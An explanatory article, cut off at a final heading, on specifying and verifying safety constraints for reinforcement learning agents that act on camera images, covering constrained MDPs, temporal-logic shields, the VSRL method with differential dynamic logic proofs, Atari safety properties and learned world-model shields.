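# Specifying safety constraints for reinforcement learning agents that see through images: who writes the specification and how it is verified

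## From a safety requirement to a rule over images

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns to act by trial and error. People state safety rules in terms of things such as pedestrians, forklifts and edges, but an agent that works from a camera receives only the colour and brightness of pixels. To constrain such an agent, someone has to choose which things matter, write the rule down precisely, and supply a procedure that finds those things in an image.

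At each discrete time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and returns a numerical reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) state the agent's objective as maximizing the expected value of the return R = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

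When an agent sees through a camera, its observation differs from the state. The state is the full condition of the surroundings, including where the robot, the shelves and the people are and how fast each is moving. The observation is what the sensors deliver. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, none of which is the distance to the nearest person.

In a hypothetical example, a wheeled robot with a camera carries parcels through a warehouse, and the owner wants it to keep away from people.

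### Why a penalty is not a constraint

The owner's engineer might subtract points when the robot comes too close. Suppose each delivered parcel earns 1 point, and a shortcut through the packing area lets the robot deliver one extra parcel but puts it within a metre of a packer for two time steps. A reward-maximising agent takes the shortcut if the penalty is 0.4 points per close step, because it gains 0.2 points overall, but goes round if the penalty is 0.6, because the shortcut would lose it 0.2 points. If the owner later doubles the value of a parcel, the agent will take the shortcut again, even though the penalty has not changed.

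Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify two faults in this arrangement. First, nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. Too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may give an agent that learns nothing. Second, even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not limit accidents during training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar argument about deep learning in general. In one of their experiments, it took seven training runs to find a penalty that made at least half of a neural network's parameters zero. They add that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering one relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas anyone can check and contest a stated limit.

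The alternative is to keep the two quantities apart. A cost function charges the agent a number cₜ for each unsafe step, and the designer sets a limit κ on the total. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem, which the field calls a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ κ

Here E is the average over all runs the policy might produce. The cost can be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, or vary with the distance to the boundary. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows both.

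Because the limit applies to an average, a robot allowed one close step per shift could have none for 99 shifts, spend 100 steps beside a packer in the next, and still be within the limit. *E²CFD* (2024), a paper on designing cost functions with language models, therefore distinguishes the ordinary limit from a zero-violation requirement, in which κ is 0. If costs are never negative, an average of zero means that every shift has zero cost.

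In some problems, no penalty can guarantee the constrained answer. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives an example with two states and two scores, a reward and a constrained score whose average must not fall below zero. Only one step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay and score zero on both, or move right and earn +1 in reward and −1 on the constrained score. An agent that starts on the right earns +1 on both. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, the post's formulas give a best policy that moves right from there one time in three. Always moving breaks the limit, and never moving earns half the reward of the best policy. But a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that does not randomise, so whatever the penalty, always moving or never moving scores at least as well as the correct mixture.

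None of this determines what the cost function should penalize. Ray and colleagues report the objection that a designer who can write a bad reward can also write a bad cost function, so constraints only move the problem elsewhere. They reply that a cost function, like a reward, can be trained on people's judgements, and that a rule against striking humans carries over from one task to the next. This reply seems right but incomplete, because the warehouse robot's cost function has to start from an image, and somebody has to build the connection from image to cost.

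### Five steps for a warehouse robot

The work begins with a plain-language requirement that the robot keep away from people. This might be meant to stop the robot from colliding with people, startling them, or blocking their way to an exit, and each of these harms calls for a different rule. The owner, a safety officer, the packers, or a legislator could decide which harm to rule out.

The next step is to choose the predicates, the yes-or-no statements from which the rule will be built. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give "The robot is at a safe distance from a human" as an example. For the warehouse, the predicates could be "a person is present" and "the distance exceeds one metre", but both need to be defined more precisely. Someone has to decide whether a driver inside a forklift cab counts as a person, and whether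 the distance is measured from the robot's centre, its casing, or the edge of an overhanging parcel. An engineer usually makes these decisions, though a packer may know better which cases come up.

The third step turns the predicates into a formula. Temporal logic adds to the ordinary "and", "not" and "if" a few operators about time, of which three do most of the work:

| Operator | Symbol | Holds on a run when | Warehouse example |
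| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always | G φ, or □φ | φ is true at every step | G (person → distance > 1 m) |
| eventually | F φ, or ◇φ | φ is true now or at some later step | F (parcel at dock) |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ comes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before it | stopped U aisle clear |

"Until" is the basic operator. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "it is not the case that eventually not φ". The first example in the table is the owner's rule that it is always true that if a person is present, the distance exceeds one metre. The rule sets no limit on distance when nobody is present. By definition, the "until" example also requires the aisle to become clear at some point. A supervisor who tells a driver to wait until the aisle is clear does not promise that it will be. A related language, signal temporal logic, works with measured quantities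 and time limits, and it can return the smallest margin over a whole run (0.3 metres, say) instead of only a yes or no.

Tumova and colleagues describe two ways to obtain the formula. A person can supply it explicitly, either in symbols or through structured English, a graphical interface or a language model that translates a sentence. Alternatively, a program can learn it from examples of good and bad behaviour.

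The steps up to this point do not require images. In the textbook account, a labelling function lists the predicates that are true in each state. The warehouse robot has no access to the state, so someone has to build a substitute that works from pixels. This substitute, called the grounding, is typically a neural network that finds people in the image, combined with a way to estimate their distance. The decisions at this step are less visible than a formula and include which images train the network, who labels them, and how confident the network must be before its output counts as a person. A confidence threshold of 0.3 will miss fewer people than one of 0.7, but it will also stop the robot more often for objects mistaken for people, such as coat racks. The labellers and the firm that sells the detector take part in these decisions, perhaps without having seen the requirement.

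Enforcement is the last step, and the engineers who train or deploy the agent usually handle it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods into three categories: shaping the reward, adding a cost function, and blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs.

### How a shield blocks an action

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield, the component that blocks unsafe actions, before learning starts. They use the safety formula and an abstraction, which is a coarse model, with finitely many states, of how the environment can respond to the agent's actions. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the abstraction allows. The algorithm starts with a list of the forbidden states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into a listed one, until there are no more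 to add. The shield then permits any action that is certain to keep the agent out of the listed states. It can act before the agent chooses, by supplying a set of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one.

The paper's running example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water enters at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres before the valve may close again. This limit follows from the formula and the abstraction rather than being written into the specification.

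A warehouse shield would have to plan ahead in the same way. When the robot moves at 1.5 metres a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.125 metres to stop. It travels another 0.15 metres between frames if the camera takes ten a second. So the shield must start braking about 2.3 metres from a person who stands still.

A packer can, however, walk right up to a parked robot. No action by the robot can then keep the distance above one metre, so no shield exists for the owner's formula. Könighofer and colleagues say that the practical remedy in such cases is to lower the requirement, if possible. The engineer could require the robot to stand still whenever a person is within a metre, but even that needs an assumption about how suddenly people can appear from behind a shelf. Or the engineer could write into the abstraction that people never approach the robot. The construction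 would then yield a shield with a proof, but the proof would not cover a packer who walks up to the robot, because the construction counts any run in which the environment departs from the abstraction as a win for the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on an agent that learned from images alone. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without any divers aboard. The shielded agent never broke these rules and scored about as well as an unshielded one. The researchers computed the shield's inputs (depth, oxygen and number of divers) from the state of the game simulator, not from the images. A warehouse has no simulator state from which to compute such inputs. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield can keep the system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot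 ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

### Three questions behind the word "verified"

If a manufacturer calls the warehouse robot verified, the word could be an answer to any of three questions.

Validation means checking whether the formula matches what people meant. The owner's formula permits the robot to pass a packer at full speed at a distance of 1.1 metres, which the owner may or may not find acceptable. A proof cannot settle that, because the intention exists only in people's heads, so someone has to ask them.

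Proofs and shields are most effective for ensuring that the agent obeys the formula, taking the predicates as given, though the details of a guarantee still matter. When absolute safety is unachievable, a probabilistic shield permits any action after which the risk can still stay below a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a 10% limit over four steps, in which one action carries a 10% risk each time. Their shield permits that action at every step because a safe continuation always remains, so an agent that takes it four times runs a total risk of about 34%.

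The owner's rule can be broken even when the shield works, because the grounding may evaluate the predicates incorrectly. Let p mean "a person is present" and d be the true distance in metres, and let p′ and d′ be the network's outputs for them. The shield enforces G (p′ → d′ > 1), while the owner wants G (p → d > 1). The enforced formula implies the owner's if, at every step, the network reports a person whenever one is present and the true distance exceeds a metre whenever the reported distance does. Missed people and overestimated distances can break the owner's rule, and the shield cannot detect these errors. False alarms and underestimated distances prevent some deliveries but do not break the rule.

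Suppose the detector misses a person in 1 frame in 1,000. At 10 frames a second, an hour with a person in view contains 36,000 frames, and on average the detector misses the person in 36 of them. In those frames p′ is false, so the formula imposes no restriction and the shield allows every action, even though it enforces the rule perfectly on the detector's output.

The harm that 36 misses can do depends on whether they are isolated or consecutive. An isolated miss leaves the robot unguarded for a tenth of a second, during which it travels 15 centimetres. An engineer can cover such gaps by treating a person as present for half a second after the last detection. If all 36 misses are consecutive, for example because a packer is crouching in dark overalls, the robot can travel 5.4 metres in the 3.6 seconds it is unguarded. The error rate is 1 in 1,000 in both cases. That rate, measured on test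 images, may also not hold in the warehouse, because the robot's own movements determine which images come next. A learning agent that collects more reward where the shield does not intervene may drift towards the places where the detector fails.

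## Engineers write a formula over object positions and prove it

The Seaquest shield received depth and oxygen values from the simulator, so it didn't have to extract them from the image. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) present a method that doesn't rely on the simulator for such values. They describe the method, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), as a first approach to enforcing formal constraints on policies that act on images. In a later version with the same title, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) use the same method but describe its guarantees more cautiously.

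VSRL uses an object detector to turn each image into a list of positions, and a rule over those positions determines what the agent may do. The agent still learns from the whole image. In one test game, the agent collects crosses and avoids circles. The detector has to find only the agent and the circles, because the crosses affect the reward but not safety. Similarly, the warehouse robot would need a detector for people but not for parcels.

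### One picture per object

Hunt and colleagues trained the detector using one picture of each safety-relevant object and one background. For every batch, a program made new images by flipping and rotating the objects and pasting them onto the background at random positions. The labels came from where the program placed each object, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

The detector is a small neural network that divides the image into cells of four by four pixels. For each cell and each kind of object, it outputs the probability that the object's centre lies there, along with a correction for the coarseness of the grid. A cell counts as a detection if its probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring cell has a higher one.

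This method works because a hazard in these games looks much the same in every frame. One picture of a packer would hardly be enough, because packers differ in clothing, posture and distance from the camera. In the continuous games, the rule also uses the agent's speed and heading, which Hunt and colleagues assume come from separate sensors rather than the image.

### The formula to prove

The rule comes with a proof in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that make decisions at separate moments but move continuously in between. A robot that picks a new acceleration ten times a second is such a system. The engineers have to prove a formula of this form:

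init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

| Part | Meaning | For a vehicle approaching an obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| init | the conditions at the start | there is enough room to stop |
| → | if the left side holds, so does the right | |
| ctrl | every choice the controller may make | any acceleration that passes a braking test |
| ; | "and then" | |
| plant | the equations of motion, for at most one control cycle | position changes at rate v and speed at rate a, for up to 0.1 s |
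| * | repeat any number of times, including none | |
| [ ] | after every possible run of the program inside | |
| safe | the condition that must hold | the gap exceeds a margin ε |

In ctrl, the statement a := * gives the acceleration a an arbitrary value, and ?F discards the run unless the condition F is true. These statements describe a set of permitted choices instead of a single controller, so one proof covers every controller that makes only permitted choices, including a neural network that has not been trained yet. The proof also covers the moments between decisions, because plant may stop at any point within the cycle.

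No one can check every number of repetitions separately, so an engineer supplies an invariant J, a condition that stays true after each round. The proof has three parts: init implies J, J implies safe, and J holds after a round of ctrl and plant if it held before. For the vehicle, J can be that it is still able to stop within the gap. The program KeYmaera X checks the proof. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that verifying such systems is undecidable in theory and difficult in practice, and that each new environment needs its own verified model.

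### The braking rule in numbers

Suppose the vehicle moves at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. It wants to accelerate at rate A for one control cycle of length T, and it can brake at rate B afterwards. Before it comes to rest it will cover

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this expression for a train that must stop before a point on the track. If a camera measures the gap, the rule must add the margin ε for measurement error.

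Let the speed be 10 m/s, the acceleration 2 m/s², the braking rate 5 m/s², the cycle 0.1 seconds and ε 0.5 metres. In one cycle the vehicle covers 1.01 metres and reaches 10.2 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes another 10.40 metres. With ε added, the rule permits acceleration only when the measured gap is above 11.9 metres.

Suppose the detector reports 12 metres, so the shield permits the acceleration. If the report is accurate to within half a metre, the real gap is at least 11.5 metres and the vehicle can stop with about 9 centimetres to spare. But if the real gap is 10 metres, after a tenth of a second the vehicle has 8.99 metres left and needs 10.40 to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 3.8 m/s, even if every later frame is correct and it brakes as hard as it can. If it had braked immediately, it would have stopped just as it reached the obstacle.

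The proof is still valid, but it only covers vehicles whose measured gap is off by at most ε, and this vehicle's measurement was off by 2 metres.

### What the shield does at each step

The agent receives image s and proposes an action a. The detector ψ computes the object positions ψ(s). A function called the controller monitor, which software derives from ctrl, then checks whether ctrl permits a at those positions. If not, the shield picks a replacement uniformly at random from the actions that pass the check. The check only evaluates an arithmetic expression, so it takes little time while the agent runs.

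Hunt and colleagues' shield replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one. If it always substituted the same safe action, they explain, proposing either action would have the same effect, and the agent would have no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. A random replacement makes the result of an unsafe proposal more variable, and they expect the agent to learn to avoid that variability.

A 2018 method by André Platzer and Nathan Fulton, who later co-authored VSRL, had a second monitor that checked at runtime whether the world was moving as the model predicted. VSRL omits this monitor. It checks the actions and assumes that the model is right.

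### Four assumptions and a theorem about detected positions

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every object within a distance ε of its true position.
2. The agent starts in a safe state, and as long as it takes only safe actions, it always has another safe action available.
3. The model of the motion is complete. If the environment can go from image s to image s′, then plant can go from the positions ψ(s) to the positions ψ(s′).
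4. The model of the controller, ctrl, is complete in the same sense.

In the preprint, Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". In the published version, they call the first one strong, because no method exists for verifying that a detector's errors stay within a bound, and no compelling evidence shows that bounded errors cover all the ways modern detectors fail. They clearly don't cover a missed person, who has no reported position that could be within ε of the true one.

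By Theorem 1, safe(ψ(s)) holds for every image s in any run that starts safely and in which the shield has checked every action. The proof is by induction. The first detected positions satisfy init and therefore J, each round of ctrl and plant preserves J, and J implies safe. The theorem applies to the positions the detector reports. Its proof does not use the error bound, and the published version does not list the bound among the theorem's conditions.

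A reader who wants a conclusion about the real world has to add the error bound afterwards. If the measured gap is greater than ε and is wrong by at most ε, the true gap is greater than zero. The claim about real collisions therefore depends on this bound, which the researchers say nobody knows how to verify.

The worked example in both versions limits the perception error to ε/2, so errors in two objects' positions change the measured gap between them by at most ε. The general assumption allows an error of ε for each object, so the gap can be wrong by 2ε if both positions come from the image. With ε at 0.5 metres, a measured gap of 0.8 metres passes the test, but the objects could be touching if each position is off by 0.4 metres. An engineer who relies on the general assumption needs a margin of twice the detector's error.

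The assumption about motion is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because it applies to detected positions. Suppose the vehicle in the braking example has a true gap of 11.6 metres and the detector reports 12. The shield lets it accelerate, and a tenth of a second later the true gap is 10.59 metres. If the detector now errs by 0.4 metres in the other direction, it reports 10.19. Both errors are within the half-metre bound, and the vehicle can still stop. But the reported gap has shrunk by 1.81 metres, whereas a model with a stationary obstacle allows only 1.01. At the new speed, even full braking requires a reported gap of more than 10.9 metres, so no action passes the shield's check. Bounded errors are therefore not enough for the theorem to apply if they vary from frame to frame and the model does not account for that.

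### What the shield costs in reward

A second set of results concerns learning. Hunt and colleagues treat the shield as a change to the environment, in which an unsafe action has the same effect as a safe one chosen at random. For example, suppose acceleration is unsafe and the agent would brake with probability 0.1, hold its speed with probability 0.3 and accelerate with probability 0.6. The shield divides the 0.6 equally between the two safe actions, so the agent behaves exactly like one that brakes with probability 0.4 and holds its speed with probability 0.6.

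Every policy in the changed environment matches, in this way, a safe policy in the original with the same expected reward, and safe policies behave identically in both. The best policy in the changed environment is therefore also the best safe policy in the original.

Theorem 2 of the preprint makes a stronger claim, that if a learning algorithm converges to the best policy in the original environment, then with the shield it converges to the best safe policy. Matching the policies does not prove this, because an algorithm might converge in one environment and fail in the other. The published version replaces the claim with two theorems about policies, which state that the best policy carries over and that any difference in reward between two policies does too. Both versions define a policy as safe if the monitor permits all its actions, so an overcautious rule can exclude a policy that people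 would have considered safe and preferred.

### A valid proof about an obstacle behind the vehicle

To introduce the logic, both versions of the paper give a small example of a point that moves along a line and must not hit a stationary obstacle. The point is at x, the obstacle is at o, and the safety condition is x − o > ε. The initial condition and the test in ctrl both depend on the following inequality, where a is the chosen acceleration:

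2B(x − o − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

The initial condition is this inequality with a = −B, which reduces to x − o − ε > v²/2B. Since v²/2B is never negative, x starts out greater than o by more than ε, so the obstacle is behind the point. The plant contains x′ = v and v ≥ 0, so the point never moves backwards.

The formula is therefore true whatever the controller does. An engineer could delete the braking test, or make the point accelerate as hard as it can forever, and x − o > ε would still hold. In the preprint, Hunt and colleagues explain the result by writing that x − o < ε will always hold, which is the opposite of the formula and false from the first moment. In the published version, they changed this to x − o > ε, which agrees with the formula, but the obstacle is still behind the point.

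The slip does not affect the experiments with moving vehicles, which use other models. But it is a validation failure that no proof would reveal, because the formula is true and KeYmaera X could correctly accept it.

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, study errors of this kind in a safety controller for automated driving. They call a controller "unchallenged" if the invariant still holds without the controller in the formula, because the proof then establishes nothing about the controller. The example of the point moving away from its obstacle has this flaw. The cause is less obvious in their own example, where the engineers assume that another component never requests an acceleration that would take the car further than its braking distance in one cycle. Under that assumption, the car never reaches the obstacle,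 whether or not the safety controller works.

Selvaraj and colleagues also proved a faulty controller safe in KeYmaera X, because their model moves the obstacle out of the car's way. The model lets the obstacle take a new position in each cycle, provided that the car could still stop before reaching it. This assumption seems reasonable because it rules out only obstacles that no controller could avoid. The faulty controller checks only that the car will not pass the obstacle during the next cycle. Suppose the car stands still one metre from the obstacle and accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for one second. It ends up 0.1 metres from the obstacle and needs more than half a metre to stop. In the next cycle, the assumption rules out the obstacle's present position, so the model moves the obstacle away.

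They propose proving two extra conditions along with the main formula. The invariant must guarantee that the obstacle is always allowed to stay where it is, and it must fail in at least one situation without the controller. Both faulty models fail these checks, while a corrected model whose controller allows for the full stopping distance passes them.

Hunt and colleagues' example would still contain a small error if the obstacle were placed in front of the point. Suppose an engineer swaps x and o throughout and keeps the braking rate of 5 m/s² and the cycle of 0.1 seconds. The point is moving at 0.1 m/s, 2 millimetres from the margin. The test permits gentle braking at 2 m/s², but the point needs 2.5 millimetres to stop at that rate. The error arises because the inequality treats the point as moving for the whole cycle, when it actually stops halfway through. Half a millimetre hardly matters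 in practice, but it makes the new formula false, so a sound theorem prover could not prove it. Attempting the proof would therefore expose this error, but not the original mistake of putting the obstacle on the wrong side.

Feng and colleagues' train model avoids the difficulty by having only two actions. The train may always brake fully, but it may accelerate fully only if it would still have room to stop.

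### Four games and their results

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, which also does the learning inside VSRL. They used four simulated environments:

- In XO, the agent earns 1 point for each cross it collects, and loses 1 point for touching a circle and 0.01 for each step.
- In adaptive cruise control, a following vehicle must neither hit the one in front nor fall too far behind.
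- In goal finding, the agent must reach a green circle without touching any red ones, and the episode ends if it touches one.
- In pointmesses, the agent earns reward for clearing up messes. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and new messes appear, which it can then clear up for more reward.

The last game rewards the agent for breaking the rule, which Hunt and colleagues consider incorrect behaviour. The table gives medians over at least four runs. The XO figures differ between the preprint and the published version.

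| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XO (preprint) | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| XO (published) | 14,108 | 0 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal finding | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

VSRL took no unsafe actions, even at the start of training. In cruise control it also earned far more reward, because the most rewarding policy there is a safe one and the shield steers the agent towards it. The rewards in the last two games are less informative because, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, both agents struggled with these tasks. In pointmesses both ended with a negative score. PPO hit thousands of obstacles, but the scores do not show that it gained reward by doing so, and they are weak evidence of how much reward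 a capable agent would lose by obeying the rule.

The zeros show that the detector was accurate enough for these games, whose objects resemble the pictures it trained on.

### The authors of the rules

Hunt and colleagues based the rules for the three continuous games on published models. The cruise control model comes from a 2016 tutorial by Jan-David Quesel and colleagues on proving the safety of such systems. The model for goal finding and pointmesses comes from a 2013 paper by Stefan Mitsch, Khalil Ghorbal and André Platzer on obstacle avoidance for ground robots. Specialists in theorem proving had written and proved these formulas years earlier for cars and robots, without a particular camera in mind.

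Reusing a proof that has been public for years has an advantage, because others have had time to criticize it. Reuse also separates the people who know the formula from those who know the images. Hunt and colleagues decided which shapes in each game counted as obstacles and chose the pictures that trained the detector. They could also decide what the requirement was, because they had designed the benchmark. A warehouse owner who borrowed the 2013 model would have to ask whether its definition of an obstacle includes a packer who may step sideways, and whether the robot's brakes work on a dusty floor as the equations assume.

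### Proofs with unknown quantities

Later work no longer required engineers to know the equations of motion exactly. Feng and colleagues let an expert write a model with unknown quantities and prove it safe for all values within certain bounds. The shield starts with wide bounds and narrows them as measurements arrive. Nobody has to repeat the proof, because it covers every permitted value of the bounds.

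In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, the train is guaranteed to slow down at a rate of at least B times the lower bound on θ, minus the upper bound on φ. Suppose B is 5 m/s² and the shield starts with a lower bound of 0.8 on θ and an upper bound of 0.5 on φ. The guaranteed rate is then 3.5 m/s², and the shield must allow 14.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.95 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.1, the guaranteed rate rises to 4.65 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 10.8 metres, so the shield can let the train accelerate closer to its stopping point.

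The measurements contain noise, so the bounds are only probably correct and the guarantee is probabilistic. An expert sets a safety budget, the total probability of failure that people will tolerate, and each update of a bound uses up part of it. The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must choose the measurements without seeing their values. Otherwise it could take many measurements and keep only the one that let it drive fastest. For the same reason, the shield does not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

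Feng and colleagues tested the method on four problems. Two involved trains, one a robot crossing a river in the dark, and one a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system. In the aircraft problem, unshielded agents crashed 987 times on average during training and 25 times in later tests. Shielded agents never crashed in any of the four. Agents whose shield could not narrow its bounds were just as safe but earned less reward. In the river problem they scored −5.0 on average, against 4.2 for agents with the adaptive shield, because they never learned to cross.

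Experts still write the model, the bounds and the assumed distribution of the noise. The method must also be given a function that converts the environment's state into the quantities in the rule, such as the train's position on the track. If a camera supplied that position, someone would have to establish how far it could be wrong.

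## Researchers label game frames as safe or unsafe

Proofs about trains or cars start from equations of motion, but an Atari game's rules exist only as machine code inside an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) therefore wrote a short program for each safety property that labels every moment of play safe or unsafe. The formula is always G safe, which means that every moment must be safe, so the specifications differ only in how these programs define "safe".

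The library has 43 properties, covering 31 games according to the paper's introduction and 30 according to the section that defines the properties. Some are modest, such as the rule that the player in Double Dunk, a basketball game, must not step off the court. Others require near-perfect play, such as bowling a strike every time, so "safe" in this library often means playing well rather than avoiding danger. Giacobbe and colleagues call the choice of properties "highly subjective" and justify it by their belief that a highly reliable agent should satisfy every property at all times.

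Two groups of properties, shallow and minimal, should be easier. A property is shallow if the agent could still have avoided each violation ten frames or fewer before it happened. A property is minimal if an agent must satisfy it to reach even a tenth of a human's score. For example, hitting at least one bowling pin is a minimal property.

### Lives, points and pixels

Giacobbe and colleagues based their safety properties on the frames on the screen, the agent's past actions, the score and the number of lives. The standard software for training agents on these games reads the score and the number of lives from two memory addresses, and it reads no others. The console has only 128 bytes of memory, plus some registers and timers, but the researchers found it difficult to interpret the memory correctly even for simple properties, so they gave up on using it directly. That approach would have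 involved, for example, finding the byte that stores the gun's temperature and comparing it with a limit.

Many games have the property "do not die", and for these the program marks a state unsafe when the life counter drops. Other programs use the score. In Boxing, the opponent wins by a knockout after landing 100 hits. The agent loses points only when it is hit, so the program adds up the lost points and marks the state unsafe when they reach 100.

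Neither number is enough for Assault, a shooting game in which a player who fires too often overheats the gun and loses a life. The life counter drops just as it does for any other death, but overheating is much easier to avoid because the agent only has to stop firing. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore wanted a separate label for overheating, and a purple bar at the lower right of the screen shows the heat. Their pixel programs look for particular colours in particular places or follow objects across the screen.

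A program of this kind can mislabel frames in several ways. An almost full bar is still safe, because the agent can hold its fire, so a test that triggers a few pixels too early flags safe frames, while one that triggers too late misses real overheating. Another purple object might cross the same spot, or the bar might empty between two frames that the program examines. Unlike the life counter, which has one fixed meaning, a pixel test requires its writer to foresee everything that could appear in that corner of the screen. Giacobbe and colleagues say that pixel labelling took by far the most work and is the kind most prone to mistakes, but they give no error rate for it.

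### Every run from 30 starting points

The emulator always responds to the same actions in the same way, and the trained agents always make the same choice in the same situation, so any variation between games has to come from outside. One common way to add it is to let the game run for a random number of frames before the agent takes over. Giacobbe and colleagues used 30 waiting times, which gave 30 starting states and exactly one course of play from each. They ran all 30 to the end and looked for a frame labelled unsafe.

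The check is exhaustive for those 30 starts. It does not cover other common sources of randomness, such as a 25% chance on each frame that the game repeats the agent's previous action, which would create far too many courses of play to run one by one.

The researchers tested five learning algorithms, some in more than one implementation, which gave seven agents for each of 43 properties, or 301 analyses. In 72 of these, the agent satisfied the property from all 30 starts. Of the properties, 24 held for no agent, including the one about the overheating gun, and only 4 held for every agent. Three of those 4 were minimal properties, which an agent learns to satisfy anyway while collecting points. Agents that earned more reward tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%.

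Giacobbe and colleagues found that an agent fully satisfied its property in only 24% of their analyses. In most analyses, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. One agent, trained with an algorithm called DQN, failed 26 of the 43 properties from every starting point. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which suggests that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time and that violations are relatively rare.

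The researchers take the all-or-nothing pattern as a sign that their properties are robust to small variations in play. But faulty labels could produce the same pattern, because a program that misreads the heat bar would probably misread it in all 30 runs.

### A shield that plays ahead

Giacobbe and colleagues then built a shield that tests actions on the emulator before the agent takes them. The shield follows the agent's choices for a fixed number of steps, H, and checks the label of every state it reaches. If all of them are safe, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield returns to the present state and searches for another action that can begin a safe sequence of H steps, giving priority to the actions the agent prefers. If no safe sequence exists, the agent carries out its original choice. In Freeway, where a bird has to cross a busy road, the shield blocks the action "up"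 when it would put the bird in front of a car.

With n actions available at each step, looking H steps ahead can mean trying up to nᴴ sequences. The console has 18 actions, so there are up to 1.9 million sequences for 5 steps and 3.6 trillion for 10. The search is usually much shorter because the agent's own choice is safe in most states.

The tests used a 5-step search and two agents, DQN and the stronger IQN. With the shield, both agents satisfied all the shallow properties from every start, without further training. The gun in Assault no longer overheated. But DQN still had no safe runs out of 30 on 26 properties, and IQN had none on 21. In Bowling, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses every pin, which is much further ahead than the shield can search.

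A short look-ahead can also let the agent take an action after which safety can no longer be guaranteed. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water-tank example, a shield that looked only one second ahead would allow the agent to open the valve at 97 litres, since the tank would then hold at most 99. But the valve would have to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank could overflow. Their shield avoids this because it considers the whole future.

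The other limitation is that the shield needs an emulator it can run forwards and reset many times a second, and a warehouse doesn't have one.

### A learned model replaces the emulator

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes an agent that learns a world model, a set of neural networks that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that list. Another network estimates whether a latent state violates the specification. Before each action, the shield samples imagined futures and intervenes if too many of them contain a violation. In one setting, it samples 20 futures and intervenes if more than 15% of them, meaning at least four, are unsafe.

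The test environment was a grid that the agent sees as a small colour image. It has to reach black squares and avoid red ones. The label comes from the simulator, which reports at every step of training whether the agent is on a red square, so nobody has to read pixels or mark frames. The researchers judged the result by counting violations, averaged over five trained agents:

| Violations | No shield | Emulator shield | Learned shield |
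| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per test episode, fixed grid | 2.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Per test episode, changing grids | 33.7 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Total in training, fixed grid | 2,306 | 0 | 1,262 |
| Total in training, changing grids | 15,309 | 0 | 14,018 |

The learned shield prevented most violations after training, but few during training on the changing grids, because it can recognize a red square only after the agent has stepped on some. An untrained shield can also label every state unsafe, which stops the agent from exploring and the label network from improving. He and colleagues therefore left the shield off at first and introduced it gradually. They acknowledge that the method loses the formal guarantees of earlier shields, because its predictions are only as good as the learned model.

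### People mark the spills

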